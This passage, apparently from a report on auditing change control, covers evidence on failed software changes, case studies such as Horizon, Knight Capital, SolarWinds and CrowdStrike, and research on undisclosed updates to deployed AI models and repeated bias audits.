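For an auditor, the biggest limitation is DORA's definition of failure. A release that makes the match overpay suppliers does not degrade the service, so it would not be counted as a failure until someone noticed the overpayments. Outside approval could catch such errors without affecting DORA's results, but there is no evidence that it does.

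Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* surveyed more than 2,400 people and sorts companies into four groups. The group with the most approvals also had the most automation and the most confidence in its change management, but it had a low rate of successful changes. Its respondents said that approvers often rubber-stamped changes and that teams regularly bypassed the process without consequences. The IT Process Institute's high performers, by contrast, enforced their process, which suggests that a strict procedure does little good if nobody enforces it.

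Some of the report's other results are circular. It counts a process as more efficient if changes need only one approval, then finds that companies with heavy approval are nine times more likely to be inefficient. Puppet and CircleCI also sell tools for automating this work.

### Incident records from British finance

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (unrelated to the American farm-lending agency with the same initials) published a review in 2021 that used firms' own records of changes and incidents in 2019. How much harm changes cause depends on which incidents one counts:

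| Incidents | Share caused by changes |
|---|---|
| Operational incidents reported to the regulator, October 2017 to September 2018 | 20% |
| Material incidents reported to the regulator, 2019 | 17% |
| All customer-facing incidents at the firms reviewed, 2019 | 7.4% |
| High-severity incidents at the firms reviewed, 2019 | 24% |

The first figure comes from the Investment Association (2021), the second from Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021), in *Implementing Technology Change*, and the last two from Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. Changes cause a minority of incidents, but these tend to be serious.

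Most changes still caused no incidents. FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK's financial firms still rely on legacy tech* reports that the average firm made about 35,000 changes in the year. According to Out-Law News, 1.6 percent of changes led to an incident. That is about 560 incidents per firm, about 80 of which affected customers. The incident rate was 3.8 percent for major changes and 1.5 percent for emergency changes.

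Emergency changes had a low failure rate even though they skip some of the usual steps. The regulator suggested this may be because firms are more alert to the risks in an emergency. Many emergency fixes are probably also small, so the low rate does not show that the skipped steps were useless.

Change advisory boards approved 93 percent of the major changes they reviewed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the regulator as saying that some firms' boards rejected no changes all year. Most firms had nevertheless said they were confident in their oversight. Osborne Clarke attributes this confidence partly to response bias, because the regulator's other findings did not support it.

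A board that approves most changes can still be useful. If a board reviews 100 major changes and rejects 7, and 3.8 percent of the other 93 fail, that is between 3 and 4 failures. If all 7 rejected changes would have failed, the board prevented about two-thirds of the failures. If they were no worse than the others, it prevented about 7 percent. Nobody releases the rejected changes, so nobody can tell from the records which is closer. A board that rejects nothing can still help if staff prepare more carefully because they expect questions, or if it spots two teams planning conflicting changes for the same night.

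Moyle and colleagues report that firms with more frequent releases had more successful changes, though the factors behind success are hard to separate. DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to save up changes for large releases, and its 2019 data supported this. But smaller releases don't necessarily mean fewer failures. If a team splits one major change into five parts, each with an independent 1.6 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 8 percent, twice the rate for major changes. Each failure affects less, though, and staff can find and reverse it more easily.

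### More changes and thinner review

AI coding tools have made changes much cheaper to write. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output of pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

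| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

An auditor who sampled 25 changes from the later period would find about eight with no human review. It would be harder to detect that the remaining reviews had become less thorough, because the records show an approval whether or not the reviewer examined the change carefully.

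The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and that the company may have used AI for safer changes.

Other evidence on individual changes is fairly reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five AI coding agents with 4,027 by people in public repositories. Within 90 days of being merged, 11.5 percent of the human changes were followed by a reversal, compared with 6.1 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 percent for Devin. The other three agents did about as well as people. Kraishan identified reversals from the descriptions of later edits to the most-changed file, so some may have undone a different change. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found that 3.45 percent of patches by AI agents and 7.40 percent of those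 by people might break other code. In both comparisons people chose which tasks to give the agents, and Kraishan's data end in July 2025, before much more capable agents appeared.

Data on whole organizations are less favorable. DORA's 2025 survey had about 5,000 respondents, according to TechTarget. Google Cloud (2025) reports that AI adoption was still associated with less stable software delivery, which it attributes to weak testing and slow feedback. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses records from the systems of 22,000 developers to compare each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use. In the high-use quarters, incidents per pull request were 243 percent higher and merges without any review were 31 percent higher. Companies with strong engineering practices did no better, which contradicts DORA's view that good foundations protect companies.

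The 243 percent rise in incidents per pull request warrants caution. Faros also reports 58 percent more incidents a month and 16 percent more merged pull requests per developer, which together imply a rise of only about 36 percent if the number of developers stayed constant. The three figures may come from different teams, or a few teams with very low starting rates may dominate the average. Faros sells software for measuring engineering work, and its comparison can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes over the same two years.

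The number of changes may matter more than the failure rate. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post on a later DORA report, gives a modeled rise in the failure rate from 5 to 6 percent after AI adoption. At those rates, the manufacturer would go from 100 failures in 2,000 changes to 360 in 6,000. Of the 260 additional failures, 200 would occur even if the rate stayed at 5 percent.

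### What a signature is worth

The IT Process Institute and DORA disagree less than they seem to, because the institute asked how thoroughly companies controlled their changes, while Forsgren and colleagues mainly compared who approved them. Forrester's *The New Change Management* makes the same distinction. In Forrester's survey, effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not correlated with availability or the failure rate. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by a colleague, recorded in the development tools and backed by automated tests and monitoring. An auditor could accept that as segregation of duties.

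An approval board can therefore be poor at catching faulty changes in a company with good change control. Suppose that 4 percent of changes contain a fault, and a board approves 93 percent of sound changes and 85 percent of faulty ones. Then 3.7 percent of approved changes still contain a fault. Automated tests that catch 80 percent of the faults and pass every sound change would lower the share to 0.8 percent. These figures are invented. An auditor can estimate the real ones for a company's tests by planting faults, but few companies know how often their approvers catch a fault.

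Signatures still matter as evidence of authorization and as a protection against fraud, which the surveys did not measure. But an auditor who finds 25 valid signatures mainly learns that staff follow the approval procedure. To conclude that the changes work, the auditor needs to know which faulty changes the approvers and tests would have stopped.

One way to find out is to start with the failed changes. At the British firms' rate of 1.6 percent, the manufacturer would have about 32 a year, few enough to read them all. For each one, the auditor can look up who approved it, which tests it passed, how large it was and how long the fault went unnoticed. If all 32 had complete approvals, the approvals did not stop those faults, and the auditor should give more weight to the tests. If most came from a few very large releases, the auditor should sample those releases separately. The list omits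 faults nobody has noticed, so it can't replace direct tests of the match.

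## Documented failures of change control

Usually only insiders can study a company's failed changes, but in a few cases courts, regulators or the companies themselves have published enough to show what the approvals and tests missed. Four of these are the British Post Office's Horizon system, Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012, the SolarWinds hack of 2020 and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The cases can show which standard audit tests would have caught each fault. They can't give a failure rate, because they are well known because they went badly wrong. A rate also needs a count of the changes that went well, like the one behind the British finance regulator's figure of 1.6 percent.

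### What the Post Office's auditor found

The Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system run by Fujitsu, in its branches in 2000 and replaced it with an online version, HNGX, in 2010. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, recorded each sale and payment in Horizon, which calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster pay the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Many blamed the software. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions.

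HNGX passed summaries of the branches' transactions to POLSAP, the system behind the Post Office's financial statements. Ernst & Young (now EY) audited those statements and sampled changes to both systems. It reported the results in Ernst & Young's *Management letter for the year ended 27 March 2011* (2011) and, a year later, in Ernst & Young's *Control themes and observations* (2012):

| | Year to March 2011 | Year to March 2012 |
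|---|---|---|
| **POLSAP changes sampled** | 18 | 17 |
| No evidence of authorization before development | 5 | 1 |
| No evidence of testing | 9 | None reported, but 6 lacked the tester's name |
| No evidence of Post Office approval before release | 4, of which 1 did not need it | 1, and 4 more lacked the approver's name |
| **HNGX changes sampled** | 30 | 28 |
| No evidence of testing by the Post Office | 30 | 28 |

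The available copy of the 2011 letter is evidently a draft, since it is dated "XX August 2011." That November, Ernst & Young sent the Post Office's parent company *Control themes and observations for the year ended 27 March 2011* (2011), which lists the same kinds of weaknesses without the sample counts.

Nine of the 18 POLSAP changes had no test records. If the 18 were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of the year's changes without test records is 26 to 74 percent. The auditor had little need for a larger sample to conclude that the control wasn't working.

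The auditors had evidence that Fujitsu had tested all but one of the HNGX changes in the 2012 sample. The gap was in testing by the Post Office, whose staff were better placed to know how a pension payment or a stamp sale should appear in a branch's accounts.

The access findings were at least as serious. Between April and November 2010, five users with access to the POLSAP development system also moved 30 changes into production. For HNGX, 122 accounts could install changes on branch counters and 114 could do so on central systems. Ernst & Young checked 25 accounts with such access and found that 11 should not have had it, nine because their owners had left Fujitsu. Nobody independently reviewed a system-generated list of changes in production, so an unauthorized change could easily have gone unnoticed.

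### Relying on the systems anyway

Despite these findings, the auditors relied on the general controls over HNGX and POLSAP. Ernst & Young told the parent company, Royal Mail, that it had "ultimately obtained mitigating audit evidence," but did not describe that evidence in the letter.

In the same letter, the firm declined to rely on the general controls over one of Royal Mail's own payroll systems, because developers could put changes into production and the system had no way to log and review them. Instead, the auditors tested larger payroll samples, checked source data and recalculated the reports they used.

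That approach would have been much harder for Horizon. Given the number of transactions and the spread of the branches, Ernst & Young thought it "arguable" whether it could do enough direct checking to form an opinion without relying on the systems. An auditor in that position has a strong incentive to find evidence that justifies relying on them. The evidence may have been good, but outsiders can't tell from the letter.

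The auditors' findings sounded milder as others passed them on. In an internal email, *Post Office Account*, Fujitsu's account director, Long (2011), told senior colleagues that the auditors were generally satisfied with the "robust user management processes" for access to HNGX. Long then mentioned the problem with developers' access and listed the four recommendations the auditors had rated high.

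In December 2011 the Post Office's finance director, Chris Day, prepared *Update on Post Office Limited Horizon Controls and Relationship with Fujitsu* for the audit committee of its parent company, Royal Mail. Day reported that the auditors had found weaknesses but had been able to rely on the systems' controls after more testing. Day also wrote that the Post Office was fully confident in Horizon, remained satisfied that money missing from branches was due to theft, and did not believe that the branch balances were corrupt, because of its controls.

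Ernst & Young's work could not support that conclusion about individual branches. In each letter, the firm warned that it had reviewed controls to help it form an opinion on the accounts as a whole, and that the review should not be taken as showing there were no other weaknesses.

### A better rating for the same access

A Post Office briefing for its chief executive in May 2012 reported that audit findings had fallen from ten, four of them high-risk, to seven, none high-risk, since the previous audit. Specific recommendations had fallen from over 70 to 25. In August, Ernst & Young acknowledged improvement in both systems but still wrote of "significant control weaknesses."

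Part of the disagreement was over whether anomalies in maintenance changes counted as findings. In Post Office's *Management Response and Summary of E&Y Financial Audit Findings 2011/12*, managers counted 35 anomalies in HNGX changes and discounted 26 as "null findings" because they involved maintenance. The auditors accepted that 19 of the 28 changes without Post Office tests were maintenance, but kept them in the letter and recommended that business users test both fixes and maintenance changes. The managers' position is reasonable for an antivirus update but weaker for a fix that could alter how the system calculates a branch's cash.

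In both years, the auditors reported that a role called APPSUP had inappropriate privileges on the database that held the branches' transactions, a finding that later became central to the court case. In 2012 the Post Office replied that it considered the privileges on HNGX appropriate for maintaining the system and that it monitored their use.

The judge in the High Court case, Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found that this monitoring was inadequate. Fujitsu's whole support team had held the APPSUP role for many years, although internal documents said they should not have it. The experts for both sides agreed that someone with the role could do almost anything. Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and some of the transactions they inserted would look like the subpostmaster's own. Fraser called the powerful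 access roles "effectively unaudited":

- Before 2009 Fujitsu kept no logs of privileged users at all.
- From 2009 to July 2015 the logs showed only when a user logged on and off, and not what the user did.
- Staff used the APPSUP role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day, but the experts couldn't establish much about why.
- Fujitsu had a separate record of manual changes to data, but staff completed a substantial share of the entries afterwards. In many cases the person who raised an entry was also the one meant to monitor the work.

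The auditors' standard tests had worked in 2011, when they found serious weaknesses in both the sample of changes and the access lists. The follow-up was less effective, because someone checking whether the Post Office had acted on the recommendations would have found new forms, monthly meetings and fewer privileged accounts. An auditor had to open a log and try to find out what one user had done on one day to discover that the monitoring couldn't work.

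None of this establishes that poor change control caused the false shortfalls. Some of the bugs were years older than the 2011 letter, and the auditors did not link any sampled change to an error in a branch. Fraser did find that some fixes had introduced new problems.

### The same firm on both sides

Fujitsu at first said that an independent report on its controls would cost too much, but by May 2012 it had agreed to pay Ernst & Young to write one under ISAE 3402, starting with the 2012–13 financial year. The Post Office expected its own auditors, also from Ernst & Young, to use the report as "a trusted source of evidence" and investigate less themselves. The auditors planned to do so, depending on the opinion in the report. Ernst & Young later wrote a service auditor's report for Fujitsu.

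The arrangement had a practical advantage, because the firm knew what evidence its own audit would need. But a customer's auditor is supposed to question the service auditor's competence and tests, and a firm is unlikely to question its own work as hard as a competitor's.

The limited logs also remained in use for more than two years after the end of the first year the report was meant to cover. If one of the controls had been a monthly review of privileged users' logs, a service auditor could have confirmed that managers held every review and then reported no exceptions, even though the logs couldn't show what anyone had done. When Fraser explained why the access controls were inadequate, he cited Ernst & Young's 2011 findings but no service report.

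### Too small for the accounts

On October 4, 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch paid a telephone bill of £76.09. Horizon's records showed that someone had reversed the payment, and the Post Office charged the subpostmaster that amount. He paid but denied reversing anything, and brought in a forensic accountant. Data from Credence, a system the Post Office used to examine branch transactions, indicated that he had made the reversal, but Fujitsu's protected record of counter activity showed that he had not.

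Two years before the Lepton case, Ernst & Young had found that developers at another supplier, Logica, could move their own changes to Credence into production, and that some users could alter reports without a request, test or approval. The 2011 audit did not cover Credence, so Ernst & Young could not say whether the Post Office had fixed these problems. There is no sign that an uncontrolled change misled the investigators at Lepton. But an auditor can reasonably leave out a system that has little effect on the financial statements, even if the company uses it to decide whether to accuse someone of dishonesty.

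Suppose the auditor treated errors of £5 million or more (an invented figure) as material to the Post Office's accounts. Reaching that amount would take more than 65,000 errors the size of Lepton's. In 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked about a possible error of £24,000 at one branch. An error that size could easily bankrupt a subpostmaster, but reaching £5 million would take 209 of them in one year, all in the same direction.

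Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel out in the company's total, but each subpostmaster is responsible for only one branch. When a subpostmaster paid a false shortfall, they bore the loss, and the branch's cash matched Horizon's figure again, which removed the visible sign of the error.

An auditor could therefore have been right that the Post Office's accounts were free of material error even though Horizon's figures for hundreds of branches were wrong. Materiality depends on who will rely on the figures, and the auditor had set the threshold for readers of the company's accounts. A subpostmaster accused of taking £24,000 needed evidence about one branch, to a much higher standard. Compensation payments arising from these small errors had passed £1 billion by mid-2025, according to government figures.

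The best way to test a disputed branch's accounts was to compare them with the protected record. Fraser saw no good reason not to do this whenever the Post Office suspended or prosecuted someone. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance, which may have discouraged the Post Office in some cases.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

The problems at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lasted 45 minutes, compared with years for Horizon's. The SEC described what happened at Knight in an October 2013 order.

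In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on August 1, orders with that marker reached the eighth server and started the old function. Power Peg was designed to keep sending small orders until it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the function kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight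 lost over $460 million.

Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but the marked orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

An auditor could have read a complete ticket for this change, with a request, test results and approval, and found nothing wrong. The problem lay in the one Knight server, out of eight, that did not have the new code, rather than in the code itself. Testing the live system with one order would probably not have helped either, because an order sent to a server at random had a seven in eight chance of reaching one with the new code. A single test is enough only if every server runs the same program.

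Comparing the hashes of the programs on all eight servers would have caught the fault at once. A walkthrough of the installation step would have revealed the underlying weakness, because the auditor would have asked who checked the technician's work. Before the market opened that morning, Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails about an error that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

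A company can record a disastrous trading loss correctly, so an auditor who looked only at controls over financial reporting might have had little reason to examine the order servers, even though a failure there could ruin the company.

### SolarWinds and the approved source code

Comparing hashes would not have exposed the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. The company published its findings on the attack in January 2021, along with a technical analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike.

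SolarWinds said in May 2021 that intruders had been in its systems since about January 2019, earlier than it had first reported. The intruders later placed a small program on the machines that compiled the company's Orion software. Whenever a build of Orion started, the program replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, then restored the original file when the build finished. SolarWinds signed the finished software with its genuine certificate and released it to customers from March 2020. It did not learn of the attack until December 2020. The company estimated that up to 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version, although the intruders broke into far fewer of them.

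Most of the usual audit tests would have passed. The code in the repository was clean, so reviewers could have read every line without finding the back door. The tickets could have been complete, with different people writing and approving each change. The release matched an approved version number. A customer who checked the digital signature would have confirmed that the software came from SolarWinds. The hash of the installed program would also have matched that of the released one, because the intruders had altered the software before anyone calculated either.

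To find the alteration, someone had to compare the finished program with the approved source. The most direct way is to compile the same source on a separate, clean machine and check whether the two programs are identical. This requires some preparation, because ordinary builds often differ in harmless details such as the time of compilation. The check fails if the intruders control both machines. SolarWinds later began building its software in parallel in separate environments to compare the results. Financial auditors don't normally make such comparisons, and testing staff access to the build machines would have given only indirect protection against intruders with stolen credentials.

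The SEC sued SolarWinds in 2023, arguing among other things that the company's poor cybersecurity violated the legal requirement for internal accounting controls. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed that claim, reasoning that the requirement concerns financial accounting. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. A clean audit opinion on a software company's financial controls is therefore weak evidence about the software it sells.

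### CrowdStrike and the faster route

CrowdStrike's failure began with an update that the company did not treat as a new version of its software. Its Falcon program runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. CrowdStrike tested new versions of Falcon extensively and released them in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files that specified what Falcon should look for. These files went to all customers much faster, including those who had chosen an older version.

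On July 19, 2024, a CrowdStrike update file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers needed repair by hand.

According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the program supplied 20 values to compare with the file, but the definition for that type of file allowed for 21. In earlier tests and files, the 21st field had accepted any value, so the program never had to read the missing one. The July 19 file set a specific condition for that field, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was also written for 21 values.

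In an earlier review, CrowdStrike explained that it had been confident in the file because it had tested this type of file in March, four files of the type had since worked, and it trusted the checker. This is close to how an auditor reasons from a baseline, but the new file was a change, and CrowdStrike had not tested it directly on a working copy of the program.

CrowdStrike would probably have passed an audit of its main release procedure. A sample of 25 of the small files might also have shown no deviations, because the checker could have examined and passed every one, as the procedure required. The weakness was in the procedure's design, and an auditor could have found it by listing everything that changed the program's behavior on customers' computers, instead of starting from the list of new versions. The small files would have appeared as a separate group, and the auditor could have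 asked why CrowdStrike didn't release them in stages, which it began to do after the outage.

Staged release would have limited the damage but would not have found the fault beforehand. CrowdStrike could have found it by testing the checker on files with known faults, including one with a specific condition in the 21st field. Loading the July 19 file on a test computer would also have exposed the fault by crashing the computer.

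## What is known about changes to deployed AI systems

CrowdStrike's small files changed what its program did without changing the version number. A deployed AI system has many more parts that can change its behavior in this way. The model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produces. Customers can get different answers from the same weights if the developer changes the instructions, filters or tools around them.

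### What can change behind one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into three layers. The model layer is the weights and their numerical precision. A company can store the weights as less precise numbers (quantization) to save memory and computing time, but this sometimes reduces accuracy. The system layer includes the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message), safety filters, tools, and routing, which decides which model or server answers a request. The surface layer is the product people use. A developer's chatbot and API may run different versions under the same name.

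| Part | Example of a change | Does the public name stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further | A dated name normally changes, but a general name may not |
| Numerical precision | A host stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 | Usually |
| System prompt | The developer asks for shorter answers | Yes |
| Safety filter | The filter starts blocking more questions about hacking | Yes |
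| Routing | Some requests go to a different model | Yes |
| Tools | A chatbot loses access to web search | Yes |

A general name, or alias, points to whichever version the company currently recommends. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Conversely, Anthropic launched two products with the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. They differ only in their safeguards, according to Nachez in *Same model, different safeguards*.

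Fable 5 also shows how much can change while the weights stay fixed. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic brought the model back after a suspension of almost three weeks, with the same weights and a new safety filter. When the filter blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026). An auditor who compared only the hashes of the weights would find no change, although some users would now get answers from a different model.

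How much of this affects the manufacturer depends on how it uses the model that reads its invoices. If it calls the model through an API with its own prompt and tools, it can put those through its own change control, but it does not control the weights, precision, filters or routing. If its staff paste invoices into a chatbot, the developer controls nearly everything.

### What nine providers disclose

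Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the company does not publicly disclose. In scoring, they count an announcement as disclosure only if it links the change to a named version and a date.

They scored nine providers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, on 29 questions about version names, release notes, retired models and safety evaluations. They also scored seven hosts, cloud services that run models for customers, on four separate questions. The providers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. Some of the results were:

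| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Publishes a central map from aliases to dated versions | 2 of 9 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

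Release notes covered new models and prices much better than changes in how existing models behaved. Only three or four providers (the paper gives both numbers) documented such changes by version.

Published evaluations do not always identify the product version tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not say which of the dated versions offered through the API, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07," produced them. Anthropic got partial credit because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that it evaluated the final released version. But some of the dangerous-capability scores in that report are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to estimate danger, but it makes the score harder to connect to the released product.

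The zero in the last row reflects a demanding test. Customers of an online payroll company can't verify from outside which program calculated their wages either, so they rely on a service auditor. The host Replicate comes closest to solving the problem, because it identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available. But an outsider who records the hash still has to trust Replicate to run the matching version.

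The name is an even weaker guide when several companies host the same model. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not have that filter. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model. A test of the invoice reader on one host is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on another.

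Outsiders can compare answers over time instead, but Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine providers' terms restrict this. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five forbid using the service to compete, which a company might or might not interpret as covering benchmarking.

One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked the evidence. More importantly, the scorecard measures disclosure and does not count silent updates. A provider may rarely change its models despite having poor release notes, or may leave changes out of otherwise good ones.

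### When an old result is safe to reuse

Developers who reuse old evaluation results have the same problem as the manufacturer's auditor, who wants to rely on February's test of the match. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, state four conditions under which reusing old results leads to the same release decision as running every check again:

1. The declared inputs of each check include everything that can change its result.
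2. The developer can tell whether any declared input has changed, usually by comparing hashes.
3. The check always gives the same result for the same inputs. If chance affects the result, old and new results must go through the same statistical rule.
4. The software that approves releases, called the gate, accepts an old result only if it is a pass, is recent enough, comes from an authorized source and matches the version, policy and intended use of the new release.

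The first condition is D\* ⊆ D, where D is the set of declared inputs and D\* is the set of all inputs that can change the result. This condition makes explicit the need to know everything the control depends on, which benchmarking also requires. For the match, that includes the shared currency routine.

A gate can't check whether its list of inputs is complete, because it checks only the inputs on the list. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a gate and tried nine ways of getting an invalid result past it, such as editing a failed test or presenting a test from another deployment. The gate stopped eight but missed a change to an input that nobody had declared.

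To learn how often such inputs change, they examined 714 public machine-learning projects that use a free tool called Data Version Control (DVC). Developers divide each project's pipeline into stages, such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it, and list the inputs to each stage. DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or a listed input has changed. For 38,083 commits, or saved changes to a project, the researchers worked out which stages DVC would rerun and compared this with the code and settings that each stage appeared to use.

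| Rule for rerunning stages | Stage runs avoided | Commits that reuse a stale result | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow the declared inputs | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Also follow imported code | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also follow the software environment | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything if an undeclared file changes | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

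A result is "stale" if something the stage uses has changed since it last ran. Using the declared inputs to decide which stages to rerun saved most of the work but reused a stale result in 3.3 percent of commits, and this happened at least once in 31 percent of the pipelines. Also tracking the code that each stage imports, which can be found automatically, cut the rate to 0.4 percent with little extra work. But this is not enough if updates to outside software libraries matter, as the last column shows. Many of those updates are probably harmless, though the researchers could not tell which.

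A stale result can still be right. The researchers read 40 of the flagged cases and confirmed an undeclared input in 36, but the change plausibly affected the output in only 14. That suggests about 1.2 percent of all commits reused a result that was probably wrong. The researchers also tried to rerun 40 flagged stages, but only three gave usable comparisons, and the output had changed in one of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from reading code.

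Stale results were most common in evaluation stages, where they made up 4.9 percent of the results DVC would have reused, compared with 2.8 percent in training. For example, in January 2024 the office that assesses homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois, corrected a script that calculates how uniform and fair its assessments are. The script had been capping estimated values at 1 when it should have kept them from falling below 1. Nobody had listed the script as an input, so DVC would have kept the old statistics. The office may not have used wrong figures, because staff could have forced a rerun. In August 2024 staff added the scripts to the input lists. DVC would have reused stale results in 83 of the 264 commits before that date and in none of the 141 after it.

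Rerunning a random sample of the reused stages is a weaker safeguard. In a simulation, rerunning 10 percent of them and declaring each missing input found reduced the number of commits with stale results by at most 22 percent, because developers kept adding files with new undeclared inputs.

This evidence from public projects does not show how often AI laboratories reuse stale evaluations, because the laboratories' pipelines are private. Many public projects are coursework or hobbies, half of those studied had four stages or fewer, and most of their commits are not releases. Laboratories may keep better lists of inputs, but their systems are also much more complicated. Reusing evaluations would save a laboratory less work when it trains a model further, because the weights are an input to nearly every evaluation. It would save more when the laboratory changes one filter or tool, if the laboratory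 knew which evaluations that change could affect.

### A fairness audit repeated after a year

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit, and accepts the result for up to a year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether such results last that long when another company controls the model.

The experiment simulated a venture capital fund. A model read a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each run, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied to signal gender, origin and an elite or ordinary education. The model judged each of the 216 combinations 25 times, making 5,400 decisions per run. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, on models from five developers, for a total of 248,400 decisions. In October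 each model also judged five other pitches, in separate runs.

Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the host had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service used for the test. Facchini requested the same dated version of GPT-4.1 with exactly the same prompts. The effects below are in standard deviations of the amount invested, and a positive number means the model gave that group more money:

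| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than ordinary university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman rather than man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than American university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The advantage of an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. A joint test of all nine effects indicated that their pattern had changed (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample and corrects for testing nine effects. The evidence is therefore stronger for an overall change than for a change in any particular effect.

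The October run suggests that chance alone rarely moves GPT-4.1's results this much, but there was no second run in 2025 for comparison. Other models' results varied more. The elite advantage for Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same name, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. With so few repeated runs, a change by the developer is hard to distinguish from the model's normal variation.

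The cause of GPT-4.1's change is also unknown. OpenAI says it changes its server configuration a few times a year, which can change the output of the same model, but no document links such a change to these results. The 2025 responses contain no record of which version produced them, so the only evidence that they came from GPT-4.1 is the program that sent the requests.

Replacing a model can also change how a bias appears. In 45 of the 46 runs, founders from elite universities got more money on average, and in the remaining run there was almost no difference. But between DeepSeek's older and newer models, the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amount that funded founders received shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts funded founders received would conclude that the model had become much fairer.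 The comparison of old and new models is cleanest for OpenAI, because Facchini tested both of its models on the same day, while the tests for the other three developers were a year apart.

Whether the 2025 audit expired depends on what the reader wanted to know. It still gave the right answer to whether these models favor elite graduates, but a regulator with a numerical limit could no longer rely on its numbers. (Facchini does not claim that the elite advantage is unfair, since education is not a protected attribute and investors may have economic reasons to value it.)

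Customers often can't plan around these changes. Developers' stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months, and no contract that Facchini examined guarantees a stable model. In the two cases where policy could be compared with practice, GPT-4.1 and a Mistral model, customers got three months' notice instead of six. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from October 8, 2026, and disclosed this in its changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's responses would not have known.

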